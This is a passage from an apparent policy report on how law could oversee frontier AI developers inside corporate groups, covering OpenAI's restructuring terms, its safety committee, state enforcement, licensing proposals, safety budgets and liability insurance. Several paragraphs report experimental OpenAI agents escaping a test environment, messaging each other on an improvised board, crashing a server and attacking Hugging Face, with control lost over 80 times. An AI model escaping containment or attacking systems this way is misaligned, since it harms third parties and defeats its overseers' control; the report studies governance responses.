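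The EU's penalties are much larger than the American ones. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €300 billion, the maximum is €9 billion. The Act refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention its parent's. In competition cases, EU courts often treat a parent and a subsidiary it controls as a single undertaking, which raises the maximum fine, but nobody has yet tested whether the same applies under the Act. If it does not, a group could lower its maximum fine by putting its models in a subsidiary with little revenue.

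### Regulating the developer instead of the model

All three state laws base their coverage on a model and the computing power used to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that coverage should depend on the company instead. Their proposal would cover any developer whose spending on advanced AI research passes a threshold, which their sample wording sets at $1 billion in the previous or current calendar year.

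They first object that training compute is a poor measure of danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performed better when it had more computing time to work on a question, along with a smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Regulators also have to decide whether training includes the computing power that generated the training data, or a failed run that the developer had to restart, and each state might answer differently.

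If a law based duties on a model's dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for them. For example, if finding that a model could help to make a biological weapon triggered expensive duties, a parent could avoid them by giving its testers less money. A spending threshold avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the testers find.

Their more important argument for corporate groups is that some risks do not come from any particular model. A company might fail to protect a valuable research secret, neglect to vet its staff, or quietly abolish an internal body that was supposed to restrain it. Rules about a model's properties do not cover these decisions. Banks are the closest comparison, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of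 what its maker does next. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, but do not endorse, the idea that regulators could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions.

The obvious way to evade a spending threshold is to divide the spending among subsidiaries. If a group spent $1.8 billion on AI research through two subsidiaries, $900 million in each, the sample wording, read literally, would cover neither, because it counts what an "individual or entity" has spent. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the problem but answer that the law already has ways to deal with it, including disregarding the corporate form, merging companies in bankruptcy, and applying banking law's tests of common control. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be easy to spot.

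The tools in that list differ greatly in strength. US courts seldom disregard the corporate form or merge the assets of related companies, as *Bestfoods* and the law on substantive consolidation show, and they do so after something has gone wrong, whereas a common control test in the statute applies from the start. The state laws already use such a test when they count affiliates' revenue, and adding the same few words to the sample wording would close its gap.

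Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that their approach could miss smaller companies if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading developers. They still expect the largest developers to create risks of their own, and they think a mixture of the two approaches, such as a compute threshold that triggers duties on the whole company, would be a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 is roughly such a mixture, because a developer that crosses the compute threshold becomes responsible for its governance and security as well as its models.

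A law that regulates AI companies must still specify which company in a group it covers. US banking law regulates both banks and their parents, yet the Federal Reserve could not establish in court that MCorp, a parent company, had to put money into its banks. An AI law that regulated a subsidiary would meet the same difficulty whenever the parent controlled the budget. A law that regulated the whole group could cover the people who allocate compute, but it would have to specify what they must provide to the safety team.

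## OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI has a charity as its parent, unlike Alphabet, SpaceX, Meta and Microsoft. To reorganise in 2025, it therefore had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. They allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, several of them about safety.

### Why two attorneys general had a say

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, registered in Delaware and based in California. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It set up a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary, and investors could earn profits only up to a cap.

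In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the plan, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have had no more power over the new company than any other minority shareholder. The nonprofit would have run projects in areas such as health care and education.

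A charity has no shareholders to object if its directors give away its assets, so state attorneys general protect those assets. This role allowed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene at OpenAI without an AI law. California law makes the Attorney General primarily responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in the state, according to the recitals to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). In Delaware, the Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

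Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's proposed restructuring in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to help analyse it. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also investigated. In May 2025, after pressure from both, OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit would keep control. Bonta's office signed a memorandum with the nonprofit on October 27, 2025, Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, and OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28. The two states' terms are nearly the same, but OpenAI also promised California that it would keep its headquarters there.

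Bonta promised only not to object, whereas the California utilities had needed a regulator's order. If he had objected, he would presumably have had to sue. But a lawsuit over who controlled OpenAI would have frightened investors, so both attorneys general had much the same bargaining power as a regulator whose approval a buyer needs.

### How the foundation controls the company

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, OpenAI Group PBC. When the restructuring closed, the foundation owned 26 per cent of the company's common equity, a stake worth about $130 billion. Its control comes from separate Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and also let it remove them.

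The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or issue more Class N shares. It needs the same approval to issue most new shares that would carry votes in director elections.

Other shareholders can also remove directors if they muster two-thirds of all shareholder votes, but they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the foundation holds 26 per cent, they would need about 90 per cent of their own shares to reach two-thirds. That figure falls as OpenAI sells new shares and dilutes the foundation's stake. Not For Private Gain estimates that a $122 billion fundraising in March 2026 may have cut the stake to about 22 per cent, which would lower the figure to 86 per cent. The foundation would choose the replacements, but a director who put the mission ahead of profit could still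 lose the job.

The foundation holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. The coalition worries that the warrant rewards speed when caution might serve the public better.

### Directors on both boards

The foundation can restrain the company only if its directors are willing to disagree with the company's directors, but most directors serve on both boards. The agreements allowed this overlap but required that, within a year, at least one foundation director besides the chair of its safety committee not sit on the company's board.

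For ten months the chair, Zico Kolter, was the only one. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards. On September 9 it added Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who advises a US government body that tests AI models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the safety committee and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In his government job, he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

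The appointment came about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades OpenAI's first year under the agreements, calls it the bare minimum, since nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. That is fair on the numbers, but Christiano adds technical knowledge that few company directors have. Taylor, who chairs both boards, said Christiano would strengthen the committee's work.

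The agreements also require most of the company's directors to be independent, but let its board decide who qualifies. Chief executive Sam Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. Several others, including Vélez, Vince and Taylor, run companies that buy its services. The Texas regulator did not let Oncor's board make this judgement alone, and barred anyone who had a material relationship with an owner in the previous ten years.

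### What the mission-only clause requires

The company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. On all other issues, they balance the mission against stockholders' interests. The coalition considers the rule on safety and security the most important concession.

California's first priority condition also put one interest ahead of others, but it governed what a parent did with its money. The mission-only clause governs the reasons for a decision and sets no minimum spending. Suppose OpenAI has 100 units of computing power and its safety staff ask for 10, which the sales department says could otherwise earn $1 billion. If this is a safety issue, the directors may not weigh the $1 billion for its value to shareholders, but they may still grant only 2 units if they honestly believe that 2 are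 enough.

They could also argue that the mission favours the sale. The mission is for artificial general intelligence to benefit everyone, and revenue pays for the research. Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who agreed could approve a wide release in good faith, even if it was also profitable.

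It is also unclear which decisions the clause covers. It applies to everything the safety committee's members do in that role and to the company board's handling of safety and security issues, but the agreements do not define those issues. A decision to halt a dangerous model clearly counts as a safety issue. A yearly budget that happens to leave the safety team short of money might also count, or it might be ordinary business. Not For Private Gain criticizes the clause for not expressly covering lobbying. Uncertainty about the meaning of "capital" caused a similar problem in California.

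The clause is stronger than the first priority condition in one respect. Sempra argued that California company law left the decision about its utility's needs to its own directors. OpenAI's directors cannot say that their duty to shareholders prevents them from putting safety first, because the charter removes that duty on safety questions. Shareholders will find it hard to sue directors who give up profit to delay a model. The clause therefore does more to protect directors who want to spend money on safety than to compel those who do not.

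It also binds directors, not employees. An engineer who restarts a risky test to meet a deadline does not break it, and the directors would be at fault only for how they supervised the engineer.

### The committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation, which sits above the company, whereas Google DeepMind's internal safety bodies answer to group executives. The committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model's release. The company had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

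Kolter, as chair, may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He must receive whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get about safety and security.

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested the delay of a model twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said the company had not pushed back. When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony partly answers that criticism. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed or why, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delays lasted or what they achieved.

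A power to stop releases does little to prevent accidents before release. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models, which had not needed release approval, escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee's oversight of model development should extend to such tests, but it can act only on what it learns, and nobody has disclosed whether it knew of the earlier warning signs.

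### Who decides what the committee gets

No concession guarantees the committee or OpenAI's safety teams a set amount of money, staff or computing power, whereas OpenAI's 2023 pledge specified 20 per cent of its compute. The closest term in the memorandum is paragraph 13, which requires the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including staff, research, models and operational support.

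*OpenAI Report Card* reads the memorandum as requiring proper staff and resources for the safety committee. Paragraph 13 does not mention the committee, though a foundation that oversees safety could reasonably ask for staff for that work. The paragraph gives no rights to the safety teams, which work for the company.

Under the paragraph, if the company and the foundation cannot agree on what the foundation needs, the foundation's board makes the final decision, and the company cannot end the arrangement without the foundation's written consent. The Federal Reserve has never had such a clear right to decide what a bank's parent must provide.

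The support also runs in an unusual direction, from subsidiary to parent. At OpenAI the subsidiary has the money, staff and computers, and the parent needs some of them to do its job.

In practice, the committee would have to persuade the foundation's board before it could use the paragraph. Suppose the committee wants 30 engineers to examine models before release, and the company offers two. The board can insist on 30 if the need is reasonable. But Kolter and Christiano have only two of its 11 votes, so they would need four of the nine directors who also run the company to vote against the company's offer. If the board accepts two engineers, the dispute ends under the paragraph's terms, and an attorney general could then argue only that the directors had breached their duty to the charity.

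### Who can sue, and for what

The terms are spread over several documents, each with different people able to enforce it.

| Document | What it contains | Who can most easily enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California memorandum | The concessions to California | California's Attorney General |
| Delaware statement | Almost the same concessions | Delaware's Attorney General |
| Company charter | The mission-only clause and the Class N rights | The foundation and other shareholders |
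| Contract on the committee's powers | The approval right over safety and security | The foundation |
| Support and Services Agreement | Staff and resources for the foundation | The foundation |

In the last three rows, the foundation is the obvious party to sue, but its directors would have to vote to sue a company where most of them are also directors. PG&E's Californian utility had a similar conflict when it released its parent from any claim for repayment. Members of the public probably have no claim under any of these documents.

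The attorneys general are therefore the main enforcers. Under the memorandum, disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, a trial court. The parents of the Californian utilities had also fought to have disputes heard in a trial court, and Bonta accepted this from the start.

The memorandum sets no fine for a breach. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to comply, for example by appointing the missing director. Bonta also reserved all his rights and relied on OpenAI's information being accurate, so he could argue that a false statement released him from his promise not to object. But the restructuring would be very hard to undo after investors had put in more than $100 billion.

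Only the foundation is a party to the memorandum, though the lawyer who signed for it was deputy general counsel of an OpenAI operating company. If the company broke a promise, Bonta's clearest contractual claim would be against the foundation, for failing to use its control. He could also use his power over charities, since the foundation's directors owe duties to the mission and the public. Not For Private Gain argues that an attorney general could, in principle, intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. To win, the state would have to prove the directors' motives. Courts can infer these from emails and pay, as the judge did in the Silicon Valley Bank case, but they have less evidence when a board keeps careful minutes.

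### What happens if the charter changes

The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to any of these steps:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that ends the foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially weakens its Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The period does not start until the notice includes all the material facts, and the Attorney General can hire experts at the foundation's expense. But the memorandum does not give him a veto, so he would have to persuade OpenAI to change its plan or go to court within a few weeks.

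The list does not include the mission-only clause. The memorandum requires that clause, so if OpenAI deleted it from the charter, it would breach the memorandum and Bonta could sue. But he would have less warning unless the deletion also counted as a change to the mission or to the Class N rights. OpenAI separately promises advance notice of any material change to the committee's powers.

The foundation can also give up its Class N shares if its board decides to, and it would then lose its power to appoint directors and its approval rights over the charter. Giving up the shares would presumably count as a change of control and trigger the notice, and the directors would have to justify it as good for the mission.

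A stock market listing could create pressure to weaken these terms, because new investors might pay more for shares in a company whose safety decisions a charity could not block. OpenAI aims to go public in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm in advance that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will remain in force after the listing.

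Meetings can help the attorneys general learn of problems earlier. Senior company executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must supply timely information about its operations for these meetings, but the memorandum does not list which incidents the company must report.

### The first year

Not For Private Gain (2026) published an assessment in September, shortly before Christiano's appointment. It checked 20 commitments against public information.

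| Verdict | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Class N control, the committee's power to delay models |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee's approval contract, meetings with attorneys general |
| Partly compliant or uncertain | 2 | Protection of teenagers, independent board committees |
| Too early to judge | 2 | The second foundation-only director, the first annual report |
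| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only clause, resources for the foundation, an independent majority |

The coalition could confirm only a quarter of the commitments. For most of the others it had no evidence of a breach, but the contracts on the committee's powers and on resources are confidential.

The coalition's doubts about the foundation's resources are the best supported. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and as of September had no chief executive. The coalition found no sign that any of the foundation's staff worked on overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors. Taylor, asked in court whether the foundation had staff for AI safety research, said that the company "ensures safety" and that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization". The agreements do not require the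 foundation to do research, but it cannot check the company's safety work thoroughly without people who have time to do so.

The coalition's argument about the mission-only clause relied mainly on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. Its monitors for the models' reasoning did not run on the tests involved. These events are strong evidence of poor supervision but weak evidence that directors broke the clause, because nothing public shows that directors made the decisions or considered profit in making them.

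The coalition also compared two of OpenAI's safety documents. The older Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches certain critical abilities. In May 2026, OpenAI published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code. The newer framework omits that commitment and largely covers models released to outsiders. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking the framework it publishes for that law, so OpenAI is less likely to be fined for breaking some of its stronger promises, which it kept in the Preparedness Framework.

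OpenAI argues that its governance works and has improved. The foundation credits the two attorneys general with helping to strengthen it, and OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. OpenAI has also promised more isolated testing environments and stricter controls on agents. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that OpenAI asked California's governor to add shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53.

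### The attorneys general act

Bonta's office announced a formal investigation of the attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into cybersecurity risks at the company. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Delaware's Department of Justice served its own subpoena.

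On November 16, Bonta sued the foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, the state did not get the information it most needed from the regular meetings.

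Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for breach of the memorandum. This is probably because he can sue the company directly and try to prove misleading statements and unsafe tests without showing what any director was thinking. The unfair competition law also carries penalties that the memorandum lacks.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as separate violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which OpenAI earned in less than three minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The total could be far higher if the court counted each customer OpenAI misled as a violation.

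The other remedies Bonta seeks matter more. He wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in its practices, which could include specific safeguards or monitoring for tests that the memorandum does not specify. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, and would continue to work with Bonta's office. The court has not yet ruled on any of the claims.

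## How these tools would work on an AI developer

California could impose its first-priority condition because the utilities needed permission to reorganise. US regulators can limit a bank's dividends because they already supervise the bank. As of December 2026, no US statute requires a company to get permission before developing an AI model, and no agency supervises a developer's payments to its parent. Several existing laws and proposals could fill these gaps. None of the proposals appears to set a safety budget or make a parent pay for one, so applying the bank and utility tools to AI requires extrapolation.

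### Where conditions could attach

| Source of power | Status in December 2026 | What the government could set terms for | Whom the terms would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licence | A framework, not yet a bill | Permission to operate | The licensed company |
| Standards body | Under discussion | Membership, which would be compulsory | Developers that belong to it |
| Emergency order | A bill in the House | Restarting a suspended model | The developer |
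| Merger review | In force | A purchase | The merging companies |
| Charity law | In force | Reorganising a charity's business | The charity and its company |
| Government contracts | In force | Sales to the government | The seller |

A licence would come closest to the permission a bank needs. On October 1, 2026, Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, released a framework for a National AI Charter modelled on the oversight of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its right to operate, and a new federal authority would license smaller ones. Companies would have to renew their approval every ten years, so the government could revise its terms. The California court left open whether the utilities' regulator could revise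 its own terms. But the framework does not define an AI company or explain how it would treat particular corporate structures, so a parent might not need a charter.

The Trump administration has considered creating a body like FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under a government agency's supervision (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a body that every developer of the most advanced models would have to join, whose rules would have the force of law and whose staff would audit developers' practices. Such a body could in principle require its members to fund safety work, though Thomas does not suggest this. A parent company with no models of its own would probably not be a member.

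The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each order must state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary could presumably require more safety staff or computing power as a condition. But a final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding of risk, so a duty to fund safety work imposed this way would last no longer than the emergency.

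Existing powers are narrower. US competition agencies can attach terms to a merger only if the deal may substantially lessen competition, and a duty to fund safety research would be hard to justify on that ground. Charity law helps only where a charity controls the developer, as at OpenAI. Government contracts are more promising. Thomas suggests that, even before Congress acts, the executive branch could make compliance with approved safety standards a condition of buying from a developer. A contract could also set a safety budget and require the parent to guarantee it, but a developer that earned little from the government could refuse these terms.

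The government has also held models back without a settled procedure. Thomas recounts that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. It could extract promises about safety spending through similar talks, but outsiders would not know the terms or be able to enforce them.

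Limits on moving money from a subsidiary to its parent need a supervisor more than they need an approval. New York may have the most suitable supervisor in its Department of Financial Services, which already oversees banks and insurers. The bill text published by the New York State Senate names that department as responsible for the state's AI law, but the law gives it no power over what a developer pays its parent.

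New federal powers may take time. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord the leading companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. Democrats will control Congress next year, but Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

### An invented group

Suppose a parent with a large advertising business owns an AI developer. Last year the developer earned $4 billion from customers and the parent added $6 billion. The developer spent $9.5 billion building and running models and $500 million on a safety unit that tests them. The developer's licence requires it to spend at least $500 million a year on the unit.

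This year the parent stops contributing. The developer cancels its next model but must still spend $2.4 billion to serve existing customers. The table shows what the safety unit would receive in three situations:

- **Fee:** the developer earns $4 billion again, but the parent charges it $1.5 billion for services that used to be free.
- **Lost sales:** the parent charges nothing, but the developer earns only $2.5 billion.
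- **Bankruptcy:** the developer earns $2.5 billion and the parent is bankrupt.

| Rule added to the required budget | Fee | Lost sales | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| First-priority duty on the parent | $500 million | $500 million | $100 million |
| Limit on upstreaming | $500 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Ring-fence around the developer | $500 million | $100 million | $100 million |
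| One year's budget set aside in advance | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |

Without an added rule, the developer has $100 million left after serving its customers, so it breaks the terms of its licence. A fine would leave it with even less, and losing the licence would close the safety unit along with the rest of the business.

A first-priority duty requires the parent's board to supply the missing $400 million before it pays its own shareholders or invests in advertising. Because the licence specifies a sum, the board could not argue, as the Californian parents did, about what kind of need counts. But the duty does little once the parent is bankrupt, unless Congress ranks the regulator's claim ahead of the bondholders', as it did for claims based on promises to bank regulators.

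A limit on upstreaming could block the fee, leaving the developer with $1.6 billion after serving its customers, which is enough to meet the requirement. But AI developers often run their models in their parents' data centres, and if $1.5 billion were a fair price for that, a rule requiring market terms would allow the payment. The limit doesn't help when the shortfall comes from lost sales, because the parent has taken no money.

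A ring-fence gives the developer independent directors who could refuse to pay the fee, and it helps keep the developer out of the parent's bankruptcy. Oncor survived its parent's collapse largely on steady income from customers who had no other network to use, but an AI developer's customers can switch to a rival. The ring-fence also doesn't protect the safety unit from the developer itself. If the licence set no budget for the unit, the independent directors could keep the $1.6 billion and spend all of it on a new model.

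Setting a year's budget aside protects the unit in all three situations, but only for that year. Square's $50 million deposit for its bank was a similar safeguard. Tying up $500 million would be a modest cost for a group that spent $10 billion on AI last year. That year would give the regulator time to find the unit another source of money, or to stop the developer from doing work that nobody could check.

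### Computing power, staff and access to models

Protecting cash makes sense in a bank because depositors want cash. Safety researchers need chips, colleagues and access to the models, and a parent company can withhold these even if it pays the full $500 million.

Outsiders cannot easily check who gets the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates Google DeepMind's computing power at between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's AI chips. The range is wide because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and other uses. A safety team with the equivalent of 50,000 H100s would have 5 per cent of the laboratory's computing power on the low estimate and 2 per cent on the high one. A regulator would need the group's own records. Some developers mainly rent their computing power,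 as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes. Their cloud bills would show the total but probably not what they used it for.

A safety budget fixed in dollars also becomes a smaller share of spending as spending grows. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. A safety budget of $500 million would have equalled about 3 per cent of computing spending in 2025 and would equal 1 per cent now. A percentage would keep pace, but the developer could then dispute which chips to count.

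The bank and utility tools would need to be rewritten to cover chips. A first-priority duty could let the safety unit's jobs run first, up to a set number of chip-hours a month, and the rest of the group could use any hours the unit left idle. A limit on upstreaming could stop the parent from taking back the developer's chips or renting them to outsiders while the unit was short of computing capacity. Jayapal's framework would go much further by forbidding a company to own both AI infrastructure and AI systems. A parent could then no longer reclaim the chips, but the developer would depend on suppliers that had no duty to its safety unit.

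A well-funded developer can hire safety researchers but still lose them, and a regulator could hardly forbid them to change jobs. It could take smaller steps to protect their independence, such as separating their pay from product launches, as Texas separated the pay of Oncor's managers from Sempra's results. Thomas suggests that the standards body could license the safety officers who sign off on tests. An officer might lose the licence for approving a bad test, but could resign instead and keep the licence at another employer.

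Researchers also need to see models well before release, because a test that starts a week before launch comes too late to change much. The FRONTIER Act would give outside verifiers access to a developer's unredacted records at any time. A licence could give the developer's own safety unit the same right, which would cost the parent almost nothing.

A safety unit that is only a department, with no revenue or customers, has no accounts to ring-fence. The group could turn it into a company that sells testing to the developer under a long contract. Under a rule like Britain's two-month liquidity requirement for critical services, the company would need access to about $83 million if it spent $500 million a year. But its only customer would be an affiliate, so the group could still decide whether the company made money, as Alphabet could with DeepMind.

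### Who decides how much is enough

There is no agreed ratio for safety work like the capital ratios for banks, and the published figures are too rough to supply one. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) puts the leading laboratories' spending on safety research and compliance at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, without separating the two. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort the laboratories' publications by title. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic, because an entry in an index of papers is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page. The share of publications about safety is also a poor measure of the share of resources spent on it, since companies may publish their safety research and keep their most valuable work secret.

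Someone therefore has to judge what each developer needs, and the state laws leave this to the developer. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a licensed private verifier to assess their governance and risk management. Each verifier would need a procedure for prescribing corrective action, so it could presumably prescribe a larger safety unit if it found the existing one too small. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, which would reward lenient ones. He compares the verifiers to credit rating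 agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would have a federal regulator set minimum standards and judge whether each developer's safety framework was adequate. A standing team of examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would inspect safety practices. Examiners who visited regularly could ask what tests a safety unit had left undone for lack of people or chips, and would learn more from the answers than from a ratio. This approach depends on the government having enough examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposal for compulsory federal testing on similar grounds. The testers could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on the agency's capacity.

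A rule that makes the developer wait would have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer may not release a model that would earn $10 million a day until its safety unit finishes a list of tests. If a staff shortage adds 60 days to the tests, the group loses $600 million, more than the unit's annual budget. The parent then has its own reason to fund the unit, without a regulator setting the amount. Managers would also have a reason to hurry the tests, so the unit's head would need some protection from them. The rule would do nothing for long-term research that no release depends on, such as the work of OpenAI's superalignment team.

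A regulator could also watch for cuts, which requires only last year's figures. A California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), comes close to this. It would require notice to a state commission, or its approval, for changes that include a material reduction of safety measures or human oversight for a deployed system. Insurers must similarly notify their regulator before paying an extraordinary dividend. The California measure covers safeguards, not budgets, so a developer could still halve its safety staff if the safeguards on its released models stayed in place.

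### Paying for harm

Capital also pays for the damage a company does. Suppose a parent with $20 billion of other assets puts a risky model in a subsidiary that has only $200 million. Each year the model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 billion of harm. If it does, the victims can collect $200 million from the subsidiary and, under the general rule in *Bestfoods*, nothing from the parent.

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, explains that victims then go without full compensation and the company has too little reason to be careful. For example, a precaution that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would prevent an average of $25 million of harm a year. But the group can lose no more than $200 million, so the precaution would save it an average of only $1 million a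 year, and the parent would not pay for it.

Compulsory insurance could change the parent's calculation. The table assumes that the insurer charges a premium equal to the average loss it expects to pay, and lowers the premium if the developer takes the precaution.

| Compulsory cover | Average yearly cost of the risk to the group | Yearly saving from the precaution | Does the saving exceed $10 million? |
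|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $1 million | No |
| $1 billion | $12 million | $6 million | No |
| $4.8 billion | $50 million | $25 million | Yes |

Weil proposes that the government require AI developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. Insurers would lose money if they misjudged a risk, so they would have reason to hire experts, monitor developers and require fixes as a condition of cover. The government would only have to check that insurers were solvent and followed standard rules of conduct. He answers the objection that insurers lack data by pointing out that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses.

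Others doubt that insurers will play this role. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw on the record of cyber insurance to argue that holding developers liable may not be the best way to make AI safer. Insurers have been pulling back from AI risks, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Weil concedes that no private insurer could cover the worst cases, citing an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. He would limit compulsory insurance to harms that private capital can pay for.

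Friedman would make the other leading AI companies pay whatever the responsible company could not, with riskier companies paying more. A company might take more risks if its rivals would share the cost, but he answers that they could be made to pay only after it had run out of money. In a corporate group, the rule would have to count the parent's assets too. If only the subsidiary's $200 million counted, the parent would keep its $20 billion while its rivals paid.

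AI Frontiers proposes catastrophe bonds, which regulators could make a condition of a licence. Investors would deposit money in a separate company and earn a high return, but would lose their deposit if a specified AI disaster happened. If five laboratories each paid $10 million a year, investors might put up $350 million to $500 million. That is at most half of the $1 billion in damage that makes an incident catastrophic under California's law.

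The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make developers liable for catastrophic harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It describes covered companies as those that "train or control" the models, which might include a parent that runs its subsidiary's AI work. The summary does not mention insurance. If only the subsidiary were liable, victims would win more cases but would still have $200 million to share.

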